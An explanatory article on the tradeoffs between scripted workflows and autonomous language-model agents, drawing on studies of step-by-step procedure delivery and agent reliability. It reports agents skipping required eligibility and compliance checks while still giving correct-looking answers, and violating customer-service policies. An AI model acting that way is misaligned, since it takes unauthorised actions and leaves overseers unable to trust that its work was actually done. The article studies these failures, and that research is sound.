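# Debuggability, predictability and safety tradeoffs in autonomous language model agents

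## What changes when a language model chooses its own next step

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It only produces text, so it gets work done when other software reads its output and acts on it. Two common arrangements are workflows and agents. In a *workflow*, programmers fix the order of the steps in ordinary code and call the model at some of them, for example to sort a letter or draft an answer. In an *agent*, programmers give the model a goal and some tools, and the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it decides to stop.

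Agents can do work whose steps nobody planned in advance. Because they choose those steps themselves, they tend to be harder to predict and debug, and their mistakes can do more damage. The people who build these systems disagree about how serious these drawbacks are and when the benefits outweigh them.

This form of the distinction between workflows and agents dates to December 2024, when Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a post with the same title that most people who used the word "agent" assumed everyone else shared their definition. Schluntz and Zhang reserved it for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They advised using the simplest thing that works, choosing a workflow when the task is well defined and an agent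 when the number of steps can't be predicted. They warned that an agent's autonomy brings higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors".

### One refund, handled twice

Suppose an online shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of delivery. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back. The parcel left the warehouse 34 days ago. A workflow for such requests might look like this:

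```
claim = model("Find the order number and the complaint", message)
order = look_up(claim.order_number)
if days_since(order.dispatched) > 30:
    outcome = "refused"
elif order.price > 200:
    outcome = "passed to a person"
else:
    pay(order.price)
    outcome = "refunded"
send(model("Write a polite reply", outcome))
```

The program uses the model only at the start, to read the order number, and at the end, to write the letter. The model can misread the number or write a clumsy letter, but it cannot pay anyone before the code has compared the dates. Anyone who reads the code can list the three possible outcomes. The program refuses the kettle claim because the programmer counted the time from dispatch, assuming that parcels arrive promptly.

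Now give the job to an agent with five tools: look up an order, search the shop's policy, track a parcel, pay a refund, pass the case to a person. The code shrinks, and the refund rules vanish from it:

```
context = instructions + message
repeat up to 30 times:
    action = model(context, tools)
    if action is a final reply:
        send(action) and stop
    result = run(action)
    context = context + action + result
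```

Microsoft's *Inside the Microsoft Agent Framework* gives much the same loop in a few lines of pseudocode. A *tool call* is a request by the model to run something outside itself. The loop ends when the model answers without making a tool call, or when it hits a limit the programmer set. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The *trace* is the recorded sequence of inputs, written reasoning, calls and results in one run.

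When the agent works well, it looks up the order, sees that 34 days have passed, searches the policy and finds that the refund window runs from delivery. It then tracks the parcel, learns that the carrier held it at a depot for over a week, and issues the refund. Nobody programmed it to check the tracking. Cases like this are why OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it takes judgment and has many exceptions.

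An agent that chooses its own next step sometimes issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. Its refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, as a real payments service would. If the customer was eligible for a full refund anyway, the refund and the reply are the same as in a run that followed the procedure, and only the trace shows that the agent skipped the check.

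### Debuggability, predictability and safety

People often conflate debuggability, predictability and safety. *Debuggability* is how easily an engineer can reproduce a failure, find its cause and confirm that a fix works. *Predictability* is how well people can say before a run what the system will do. The similarity of repeated runs is a narrower property, which researchers at Princeton have measured. For a refund desk, *safety* means keeping the harm from wrong or unauthorised actions rare and bounded.

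A refund system can be predictable and easy to debug but still unsafe. If a programmer types "less than" where the workflow's date check needs "greater than", the system rejects every valid claim and considers every expired one. Anyone who reads the line can predict this behavior, and an engineer can fix it in a minute, but until somebody notices, the system pays hundreds of people who have no valid claim. An agent's path through a case is unpredictable and its mistakes are hard to trace, but if the payment tool rejects any refund above $20 and any second refund on an order, no single case can cost the shop more than $20.

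A team can make an agent safer without making it more predictable or easier to debug. In practice, the three properties still depend on one another, because it is hard to limit an action that nobody foresaw, and a failure that nobody can diagnose is likely to happen again.

### Why the freedom costs foresight and diagnosis

If an agent can call any of five tools at each step, there are 25 possible sequences of two steps, 125 of three, and 5^10, or 9,765,625, of ten. Mohammadi's desk has seven tools and a correct procedure six steps long, which gives 7^6, or 117,649, possible sequences. The written procedure permits two of them, one ending in a refund and one in a referral to a person. These counts are upper limits, since most of the sequences are senseless (ten payments in a row) and a decent model will almost never produce them. Experiments at Amazon have measured the paths agents take in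 practice. The counts also ignore the inputs to each call, so "pay $40" and "pay $400" are the same step. Even with these caveats, nobody is going to read through all the agent's possible sequences as they can read through the workflow's three branches.

What the agent does at each step depends on everything before it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write this compactly:

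a(t+1) ~ π( · | g, τ(≤t) )

Here g is the goal, τ(≤t) is the whole trace up to step t, and π is the agent's policy, the rule that gives each possible next action a probability in a given situation. The workflow keeps its state in a few named variables, such as `order.dispatched`, while the agent keeps its state in the growing context. The agent's state is hidden in the sense that an engineer can read all of the text but can't tell from it which phrase led to the decision. A sentence about gift vouchers in the policy search at step two may affect the payment at step eight. There is also a lot of text to search, as *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages of 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens (word fragments) per run for different coding agents. The sign ~ means that the action is drawn from the probabilities, so the same context can lead to a different action next time, and deliberate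 randomness is not the only reason.

Faults are also harder to locate and fix in an agent than in a workflow. When the workflow wrongly refuses the kettle request, an engineer runs the order again, stops at the date comparison, sees that it uses `dispatched` where the policy requires the delivery date, corrects it and reruns the order. When the agent makes the same mistake, every line of the loop has worked as intended. The bad decision came from applying the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, to one long text. The engineer can reword the instructions, alter a tool or swap the model, but each of those may change what happens to other customers too. As Hutter and Pradel put it, large parts of an agent's behaviour "are not explicitly programmed", so a conventional debugger attached to the loop shows how the program calls the model but little about why the model chose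 as it did.

They tried to fix this with a debugger that stops an agent at each model query and tool call and lets the developer edit either. In their study, twelve participants found 17% of the bugs with raw logs and 60% with the debugger. That is a large gain for a tool that takes about 40 changed lines of code to attach, though the group was small. But the bugs were in the agent's ordinary program, so they could be traced to lines of code. On the other task, working out what the agent had done in a run, scores rose only from 64% to 67%.

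An early mistake also makes diagnosis harder because it changes the steps that follow. Suppose the agent opens the policy for electrical spares instead of kitchen goods and reads "14 days". It may then do everything else correctly given that belief, including calculating correctly, refusing politely and closing the case. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this as the usual way agents fail. Ordinary programs often halt with an error message where they fail, while an agent can continue without reporting an error, and the consequences of one bad decision may only appear many steps later. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the error spreads through both the agent's context and the world it acts on. Deleting the wrong belief from the context would therefore still leave the customer's case closed.

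Testing is the usual way to deal with these problems, but it is less effective here than it looks. Programmers commonly judge a set of tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. One test in which the agent makes a single tool call and then replies runs every line of the loop above, so coverage is 100% even though the test has followed only one path. Huo and colleagues point out that such measures miss what matters in an agent, including which tools it picks and in what order, and that there is no accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. A passing test is also weaker evidence than usual, because the same test may fail the next day even if nothing has changed.

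People can write tests for the agent's behaviour instead, but only for cases they have thought of. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build customer-service agents from a simulated business's records. The builders had to write their own tests. The best of them, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the hidden evaluation conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to several failings, such as not questioning the client. Another was that the tests had the same blind spots as the builders. A builder who has misread the returns policy will write a test that expects the wrong behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why human builders would avoid this mistake.

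An agent that leaves a full trace is much easier to check than one that leaves only its answer. Mohammadi had a mid-sized language model judge finished refund cases, some with faults that left the reply unchanged. When the model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged these faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, so it could not tell them apart. When told to check each step of the trace, the same model caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. Each faulty run had a single artificial fault, so real faults may be harder to catch.

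### Compounding errors and the objection from recovery

A well-known formula explains why long tasks should fail more often than short ones. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step ruins the task, then the probability of completing n steps is p^n. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a six-step refund with probability 0.99^6, or about 0.94, but a hundred-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

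Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, who credit the AI researcher Yann LeCun with an argument on the same assumptions, turn the formula round. If s is the success rate someone is willing to accept, the longest task that meets it has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For even odds, p = 0.99 gives 69 steps and p = 0.999 gives 693. So the arithmetic that makes long tasks look hopeless also means that a small gain in accuracy per step buys a very large gain in length. Nor is it special to agents, since a workflow with a hundred model calls multiplies its errors too. The workflow's advantage is that the programmer knows n beforehand and can put a check in code between any two steps.

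Both assumptions are false, and they bias the estimate in different directions. Sinha and colleagues tested independence by giving models a plan and a list of numbers, then asking them to look up numbers in the list and keep a running total. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes in later turns, which is worse than p^n implies. Larger models were no less susceptible. But Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out reasoning before they answer, stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The effect is therefore less of a worry for agents that run on models of this kind.

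The stronger objection is that agents, like people, notice and correct their mistakes. Duan and colleagues found 1,403 errors in a sample of 1,259 traces of agents using desktop programs and websites, and the agents recovered from 725 of those errors without help. Recovery typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed at the next step, and went back to the airline's page. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same kind and 47.5% of later errors of a different kind.

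The formula p^n holds up better than one might expect. Agents in that sample completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from some. Easier tasks presumably have both more recoveries and more completions, so recovery may not explain the whole gap. It seems that partial recovery didn't help and that one uncorrected error did about as much harm as several. That suggests keeping p^n but treating p as the chance that a step either goes right or gets corrected later. If the agent corrects half its errors, p rises from 0.99 to 0.995, and the chance of success over a hundred steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.61, a real improvement but still a poor rate for work such as processing payments.

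Work on success rates over longer tasks points the same way. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. He withdrew the idea in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as the task proceeds. If h is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, the chance of success at length t becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), where k = 1 is the old constant rate and the estimates for agents cluster around 0.6. This raises the predicted chance of success from 0.1% to about 6% for a task ten times longer than h, but lowers it from 93% to 84% for a task a tenth as long as h. Short tasks, such as a refund, are therefore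 more likely to fail than the old model predicted. Agents repairing their own mistakes could explain the falling failure rate, but so could differences between tasks, since an agent that is very bad at a task tends to fail early in it.

Models also vary widely in how often they recover from errors. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, which supports the expectation that the problem will shrink. But *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, corrected only 18.74% of its faulty steps on two tests of multi-step tool use.

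Whether an agent recovers from an error probably depends on whether something outside its own judgment reveals the error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites the finding that models do not reliably improve their answers when they rely only on their own judgment, and sometimes make them worse. The agent with the flight search could see that the departure field was still empty. But an agent that pays a refund without checking eligibility gets a message that the payment succeeded. Nothing prompts it to look again, and if it does, the money is already gone. Recovery works best on errors that are visible and reversible, which are also the ones that do the least harm.

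### What the freedom buys

The kettle example is the best argument for accepting this tradeoff. The workflow refused a valid claim because a programmer had not thought about slow carriers. He can add a rule for slow carriers, then one for parcels left with a neighbour, then one for gifts, but the rules can become too unwieldy to maintain, which OpenAI's guide lists as another good reason to use an agent. Anticipating cases also takes work, and a system that handles only the cases someone anticipated will predictably make mistakes on the rest.

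Agents can also save time and money. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers and found that, on tasks both completed, the agents took 88.6% less time. The humans charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents using two then-current models cost $0.94 and $2.39. A workflow written in advance would bring some of the same savings, but for much computer work nobody can write one. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and scores 72.6%. A programmer could hardly script 40 minutes of clicking through unfamiliar software in advance.

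An autonomous agent offers less when the steps of a task are already known. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared a scripted program with an autonomous agent on the same healthcare task in the same web portal. Both navigated the portal equally well, but the script classified patients' exams correctly 98.90% of the time, compared with 96.49% for the agent. The agent's accuracy also rose by 3.51 percentage points between two rounds on the same patients, an improvement the clinic could not have counted on. Agents tend to cost more to run as well. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), which compares fixed workflows with a loop in which the model chooses its own steps using the same tools, calls the extra computing cost an "agentic tax".

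Microsoft's current advice for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building both kinds of system, is "If you can write a function to handle the task, do that". For other tasks, Microsoft describes a spectrum. At one end the model picks every step, which is the most flexible and least predictable arrangement. At the other end code picks every step, and there may be no model at all. Most production systems combine the two, according to the same guidance, and the developer decides for each step whether a model, code or a person should settle it.

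For the refund desk, that could mean letting the model investigate freely with read-only tools for orders, policy and parcel tracking. Code then checks the delivery date and amount against the policy before the payment tool can run, and a person approves large refunds, as OpenAI also recommends. The customer still gets her refund for the kettle, and the agent can still check with the carrier. The steps the agent takes before a payment remain unpredictable, but it can't make the payment without passing the check. The check depends on accurate data. If the code takes the delivery date from the model's summary instead of from the carrier, a misreading at step two can still lead to a mistaken payment at step eight.

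## Amazon's experiment with releasing a procedure one step at a time

Companies usually get an agent to follow a procedure by pasting the whole document into its instructions and letting it work out what to do next. According to *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, a post from the makers of Amazon's Strands Agents toolkit for building agents, teams at Amazon use thousands of such documents for jobs from code review to incident response.

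Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, compared this with a stricter arrangement, in which a server gives the agent one step and releases the next only after the agent reports that it has finished. The agent still decides how to carry out each step but no longer chooses the order, so the arrangement falls between a workflow and a free agent. Schabert works at Amazon Web Services and Peters at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich.

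### One procedure, delivered two ways

The procedures came from SOP-Bench, a public test built on "standard operating procedures". Experts in each business drafted the procedures, and a language model generated tools and test cases, which the experts then checked (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, *SOP-Bench*, 2026). The tools are mock-ups that return stored answers. Schabert and Peters used 13 of the 14 business domains in the public release, including classifying dangerous goods, registering patients, sorting sellers' emails and detecting referral fraud. They dropped warehouse inspection because one of its tools had a bug.

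Amazon's researchers first rewrote the procedures in more exact language. They used MUST, SHOULD and MAY to mark what was compulsory and what was optional, and specified for each step which tool to call, which thresholds to apply and how to handle unusual cases. In a preliminary test on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, this raised accuracy from 61% to 83% with the whole procedure still in the prompt. The gain was far larger than any model got from releasing the procedure one step at a time in the main experiment, and it did not require reducing the agent's freedom.

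In the whole-prompt condition, the agent had the complete rewritten procedure from the start and could read ahead, reorder steps or go back. In the step-by-step condition, it had to call the `run_sop` tool, which returned a single instruction. *sop-mcp*, a public software package, uses the same mechanism. For example, after checking a company's registration, the agent calls `run_sop` again with the step number and a note such as "Registration: VALID", and gets the next step.

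The experiment used four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ministral 3 8B is small and cheap, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 are large, and the researchers consider Kimi K2.5 the most capable. Each model attempted each task once in each condition, for a total of 15,475 trials.

### How the researchers scored a run

Schabert and Peters wanted to know whether the agent had done the work behind its answer, so they compared the tools it called with the tools the task required:

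coverage = |C ∩ N| / |N|

Here C is the set of tools the agent called and N is the set it should have called. A run is adherent if coverage is at least 0.5, and *process adherence* is the share of runs that are adherent. *Grounded accuracy* is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct. *Raw accuracy* counts every correct answer, whether or not the run was adherent.

*Path consistency* also takes order into account. For each domain, the researchers listed the exact sequence of tools in every adherent run and calculated what share of runs followed the most common sequence. Each model did each task only once per condition, so this measure compares runs on different cases of the same procedure and can't show whether an agent would handle the same case the same way twice.

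The test for adherence is lenient. It does not account for the order of the tool calls, their inputs or whether the agent used the results. An agent that skips one of six required tools scores 5/6 and passes, so a refund agent that never checked eligibility could count as adherent.

### Results by model

The figures below pool 12 domains and exclude video annotation, which branches too widely for the adherence measure. In cells with an arrow, the whole-prompt figure comes first.

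| | Ministral 3 8B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM 5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process adherence | 76% → 95% | 86% → 97% | 92% → 99% | 95% → 99% |
| Correct but not adherent, share of trials | 4.5% → 0.3% | 3.1% → 0.2% | 2.1% → 0.2% | 2.3% → 0.2% |
| Grounded accuracy | 61.0% → 67.5% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 85.5% → 83.8% |
| Change in raw accuracy, points | +2.3 | −2.5 | −4.7 | −3.8 |
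| Path consistency | 53% → 58% | 65% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 74% → 79% |
| Cost per trial | $0.004 → $0.010 | $0.023 → $0.058 | $0.021 → $0.045 | $0.021 → $0.044 |

Adherence rose for every model, and correct answers that skipped the procedure almost disappeared. Schabert and Peters acknowledge that part of this follows from the design, since an agent that must report on step three before it sees step four has little chance to jump to the answer. But the agents mostly didn't file empty reports, even though they could have, since the server moves on when an agent reports that a step is finished.

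The evidence that adherence rose is weaker for the two strongest models. When the researchers required every expected tool instead of half of them, step-by-step delivery lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They argue that the benchmark can't settle the question because it doesn't list the tools each task needs. Inferring the list from successful runs of one method, whether whole-prompt or step-by-step, makes the other method look worse. Ministral was the only model whose unsupported answers fell under every definition they tried.

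Grounded accuracy is adherence multiplied by accuracy among the adherent runs. For Ministral, this was 0.759 × 0.804 with the whole prompt and 0.947 × 0.712 step by step, a gain of 6.5 points. The model followed the procedure far more often but got a smaller share of those runs right, presumably because it now worked through hard cases that it used to abandon. (The paper's main text describes this share as "roughly unchanged", although it fell from 80.4% to 71.2%.) Ministral's raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error, so most of the gain consists of answers that would have been right anyway but that the model now reaches by following the procedure.

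The larger models got fewer cases right when they received the procedure one step at a time. On these figures, Kimi would get about 878 of every 1,000 cases right with the whole prompt, including 23 where it didn't follow the procedure. Step by step, it would get 840 right, including 2 where it didn't follow the procedure. Schabert and Peters attribute the drop in raw accuracy to the removal of shortcuts. That explains all of DeepSeek's loss, but only 21 of the 38 right answers Kimi lost per 1,000 cases and 19 of the 47 that GLM 5 lost.

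Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, largely because each step sent the growing conversation back to the model. Prompt caching, which lowers the charge for text a model has already processed, would cut the extra cost, but the researchers didn't use it.

The gain in predictability was uneven. On linear procedures, such as order fulfilment, 97% to 100% of the larger models' runs followed the most common path. The number of routes GLM 5 took through dangerous-goods classification fell from six to one, but Kimi's rose from one to four. Across all 12 domains, the rise in path consistency is statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM 5. Ministral took an average of 20 different tool sequences per domain when given the whole prompt, and more when given one step at a time. Even 20 is too many for a supervisor to anticipate, though it is a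 tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

### Right answers without the required checks

In the know_your_business domain, an agent decides whether a company is safe to deal with. The first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the agent checks registration, licences, tax identity, ownership and sanctions lists before approving the company or passing the case to a person.

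With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31% to 49% of right answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed these checks. The count was 34 of 71 for Kimi and 36 of 73 for DeepSeek. Schabert and Peters write that such runs used none of the prescribed tools, but their measure shows only that the runs used fewer than half. An ordinary accuracy score would put DeepSeek at 81% on these 90 cases, but a bank using the agent would have had little evidence that it had checked anything for nearly half of its correct decisions.

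Step-by-step delivery eliminated these shortcuts for three models and left them in 3 of Ministral's 39 right answers. It also removed many right answers. DeepSeek's total fell from 73 to 35, though the number supported by checks barely changed, from 37 to 35. Kimi's supported answers rose from 37 to 54.

The excluded warehouse domain shows how an agent can reach correct answers without running the checks. Its barcode tool reported a match whenever the purchase-order number was even, which contradicted the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on the tool could score at most 59%. In the preliminary test, DeepSeek scored 45% when it followed the procedure step by step. It scored 57% with the whole prompt because it took the barcode result from the case data and ignored the tool.

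A real case file wouldn't contain the result of a check that nobody has run yet. If other SOP-Bench domains leak answers the same way, agents have more chances to cut corners there than they would at a bank, and the 31% to 49% may be too high an estimate for real work. The answer key for know_your_business also looks doubtful. In the benchmark's first public release, all 34 cases labelled "awaiting information" involve a suspected shell company and an offshore jurisdiction, which the original procedure treats as reasons to escalate. Unless the rewriting fixed this, an agent that did the checks and followed the rules would be marked wrong on those cases, which may partly explain why scores fell.

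Agents skip procedures in other tests too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers, and judged that 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. These percentages aren't comparable with those for know_your_business, because the paper used GPT-5 as the judge and also counted misstating a policy to the customer or ignoring the customer's request as violations.

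### Procedures that branch

The effect varied widely between domains. Averaged over the four models, step-by-step delivery raised grounded accuracy by 39.8 points on traffic-spoofing detection, a fraud check, and by 13.3 points on patient registration, two procedures that agents given the whole prompt had followed poorly. It lowered grounded accuracy by 14.0 points on the harder of two referral-fraud procedures and by 21.6 points on video classification.

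Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the agent's inability to look ahead in procedures with many branches. The server released steps in a set order, and the agent had to work out which branch it was on without seeing where the branches led. Suppose step 4 asks for a label on a violent video and step 9 has a special rule for news footage. Unless the agent can see the whole procedure at step 4, it chooses a label before it learns that it should note whether the video is news.

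The results on the referral-fraud procedures fit this explanation. Nandi and colleagues designed an easy and a hard version of the same job. The easy version has three tools and three possible outcomes, and the hard one has six tools and seven outcomes. Step-by-step delivery lowered scores by 6.4 points on the easy version and 14.0 on the hard one. But these figures come without margins of error, and nobody has rerun the procedures with look-ahead restored.

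Schabert and Peters also report results without customer service and video classification, because they had inferred the expected tools for those domains from successful whole-prompt runs. On the remaining ten domains, step-by-step delivery raises grounded accuracy by 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek, and changes it by less than a point for the other two models. This comparison favors step-by-step delivery because it leaves out video classification, where that method did worst. A faulty list of expected tools can't explain that loss, because the adherence test rejected hardly any step-by-step runs that gave a right answer.

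One remedy is to let code choose the branch. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond IVR*, using 703 simulated customer-support conversations. After each tool call, ordinary code read the result and selected the next part of the procedure. Their scoring was much stricter, as a conversation got zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the whole procedure in its prompt and 0.717 when code selected each part. With code selecting, even the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.649. When the customer supplied everything and every tool worked, GPT-4o scored about 0.87 with both methods. The difference was greatest when a tool failed, with scores of 0.511 for the whole prompt and 0.857 for code selection, because agents with the whole prompt often continued despite the failure. Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which runs such a system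 commercially, and the models they tested date from 2024.

A newer model gave the opposite result. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 handle travel bookings, Zoom support and insurance claims. With the entire flowchart in its prompt, the model failed in 11.5% of travel conversations, 0.5% of Zoom conversations and 5% of insurance conversations. When LangGraph, a toolkit for controlling agents, supplied one part of the flowchart at a time, those rates were 24%, 9% and 17%.

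But in this set-up another model call chose each branch, and a wrong choice affected later steps. If the model misclassified an insurance claim at the start, it went on to ask the wrong questions. Code that compares a number with a threshold doesn't make that kind of mistake. The failure rates also come from a model that rated the conversations, which can easily miss a check that the agent skipped without saying so. Taking the order of steps out of an agent's control therefore seems most justified when code can pick the branch and the model is weak.

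### Repairing the customer_service procedure

Step-by-step delivery made one fault much easier to find. In the customer_service domain, an agent diagnoses a reported problem from account data and logs, then marks the case as resolved or escalates it. In pilot runs, agents scored 14 points lower when they received the procedure one step at a time than when they received the whole prompt. The step records showed that the errors came from steps 9 and 10, which contained the rules for closing a case. The rule for ESCALATED came before the rule for RESOLVED, so the agent found a reason to escalate before it had considered whether the problem was already fixed.

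Schabert and Peters gave the records of the failed runs to another agent, which moved the RESOLVED rule to the top within 60 seconds. That time excludes the trials before and after the rewrite. The gap shrank to 4 points, and they traced the remaining gap to a different conditional instruction in step 9. The repair resembles the correction of the date check in the refund workflow, because somebody could look up where the fault was.

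The fault probably did more harm because the agent saw only one step at a time. An agent that sees the whole procedure can compare both rules and pick the sensible one. Releasing steps one at a time makes a procedure's mistakes easier to find partly because the agent can no longer compensate for them.

Step records don't require releasing the procedure one step at a time either. The researchers logged tool calls in both conditions, and they acknowledge that developers could make an agent with the whole procedure in its prompt write similar reports. The reports are the agent's own account of its work, and the server in *sop-mcp* neither stores nor processes them, so an auditor would still need the log of tool calls to confirm that a check took place.

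These repairs also favoured step-by-step delivery in the main comparison. Before the final runs, Schabert and Peters corrected procedures in four domains, using records from step-by-step runs and the same tasks on which they later tested the models. They did not search in the same way for faults that hurt the whole-prompt agents. The step-by-step agents also got extra advice, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. Some of the benefit may come from that advice, or from reading shorter instructions, rather than from the fixed order. To separate these causes, the researchers suggest handing out the procedure in pieces but letting the agent request any piece. If that worked as well, an agent could get most of the benefit and still decide for itself what to do next.

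## Princeton's test of whether more capable models behave more consistently

Schabert and Peters's experiment left open whether an agent would handle the same refund the same way tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University ran the same tasks repeatedly to test this kind of consistency and see whether agents become more reliable as their models become more capable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they concluded that two years of new models had made agents much more accurate but only a little more reliable, though some parts of reliability improved a good deal and others hardly at all.

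### Five runs of every task

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent on two sets of tasks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. In the airline tasks, agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

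Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the team set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. This left other sources of variation, such as floating-point rounding and the batching of requests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran on their default settings and may have varied more as a result.

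The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, imitating how people type ("need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls"). In other runs, the team simulated failures, such as timeouts, in a fifth of tool calls. In others, the tools returned the same facts in a new format, with `flightNumber` in place of `flight_number` and "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the traces for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or opening an account without verifying the customer's identity.

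### Measuring consistency

*Outcome consistency* is how often repeated runs of the same task end the same way. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for a task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task with p = 0.9 gets (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one with p = 0.5 gets 0. An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect 1, just like an agent that always succeeds. The researchers wanted a measure separate from accuracy, and a team can plan around an agent that fails at the same tasks every time.

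Five runs make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, because outcomes sometimes match by chance. If a task's true consistency score is C, the average score from five runs is C + (1 − C)/5. An agent with a 50% chance of success would therefore score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with a 90% chance would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Two other common measures are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With p = 0.9, an agent has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs but a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. With p = 0.5, the chances are 97% and 3%.

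Accuracy alone can't distinguish an agent that passes the same 60 of 100 tasks every time from one that has a 60% chance of passing each task.

| | Same 60 tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| At least one success in five | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five | 60% | 8% |

The second agent is better for a programmer who can generate five bug fixes, test them all and keep one that works. The first is better for the refund desk, which pays based on the agent's first answer. The desk can learn which requests the first agent gets wrong and send those to a person.

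### What improved and what didn't

The team's overall reliability score is the average of an agent's scores for consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the quality of its confidence ratings. The researchers call the last of these "predictability", but it measures how well the agent judges its own work, not how well a person can foresee what the agent will do. They report safety separately because an average would hide catastrophic behavior by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

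Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over 24 months of model releases. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. The dashboard still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026, so the study doesn't cover newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

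The dashboard also has a page for each model. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these scores for two models released about four months apart:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Same order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
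| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Whether reliability lags behind accuracy here depends on how the two are compared. Reliability rose by only 0.08, but it had less room to rise. GPT-5.5 closed 48% of the gap between GPT-5.2's accuracy and a perfect score, and 42% of the corresponding gap in overall reliability. Most of the reliability gain came from better confidence ratings and better handling of reworded requests. GPT-5.5 closed only 17% of the gap in outcome consistency, so for this pair of models, consistency is the part of reliability that lags behind accuracy.

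*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. It has improved markedly in recent models, especially the Claude models. But a calibrated agent's confidence may not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a shop could not use its ratings to decide which refunds a person should check.

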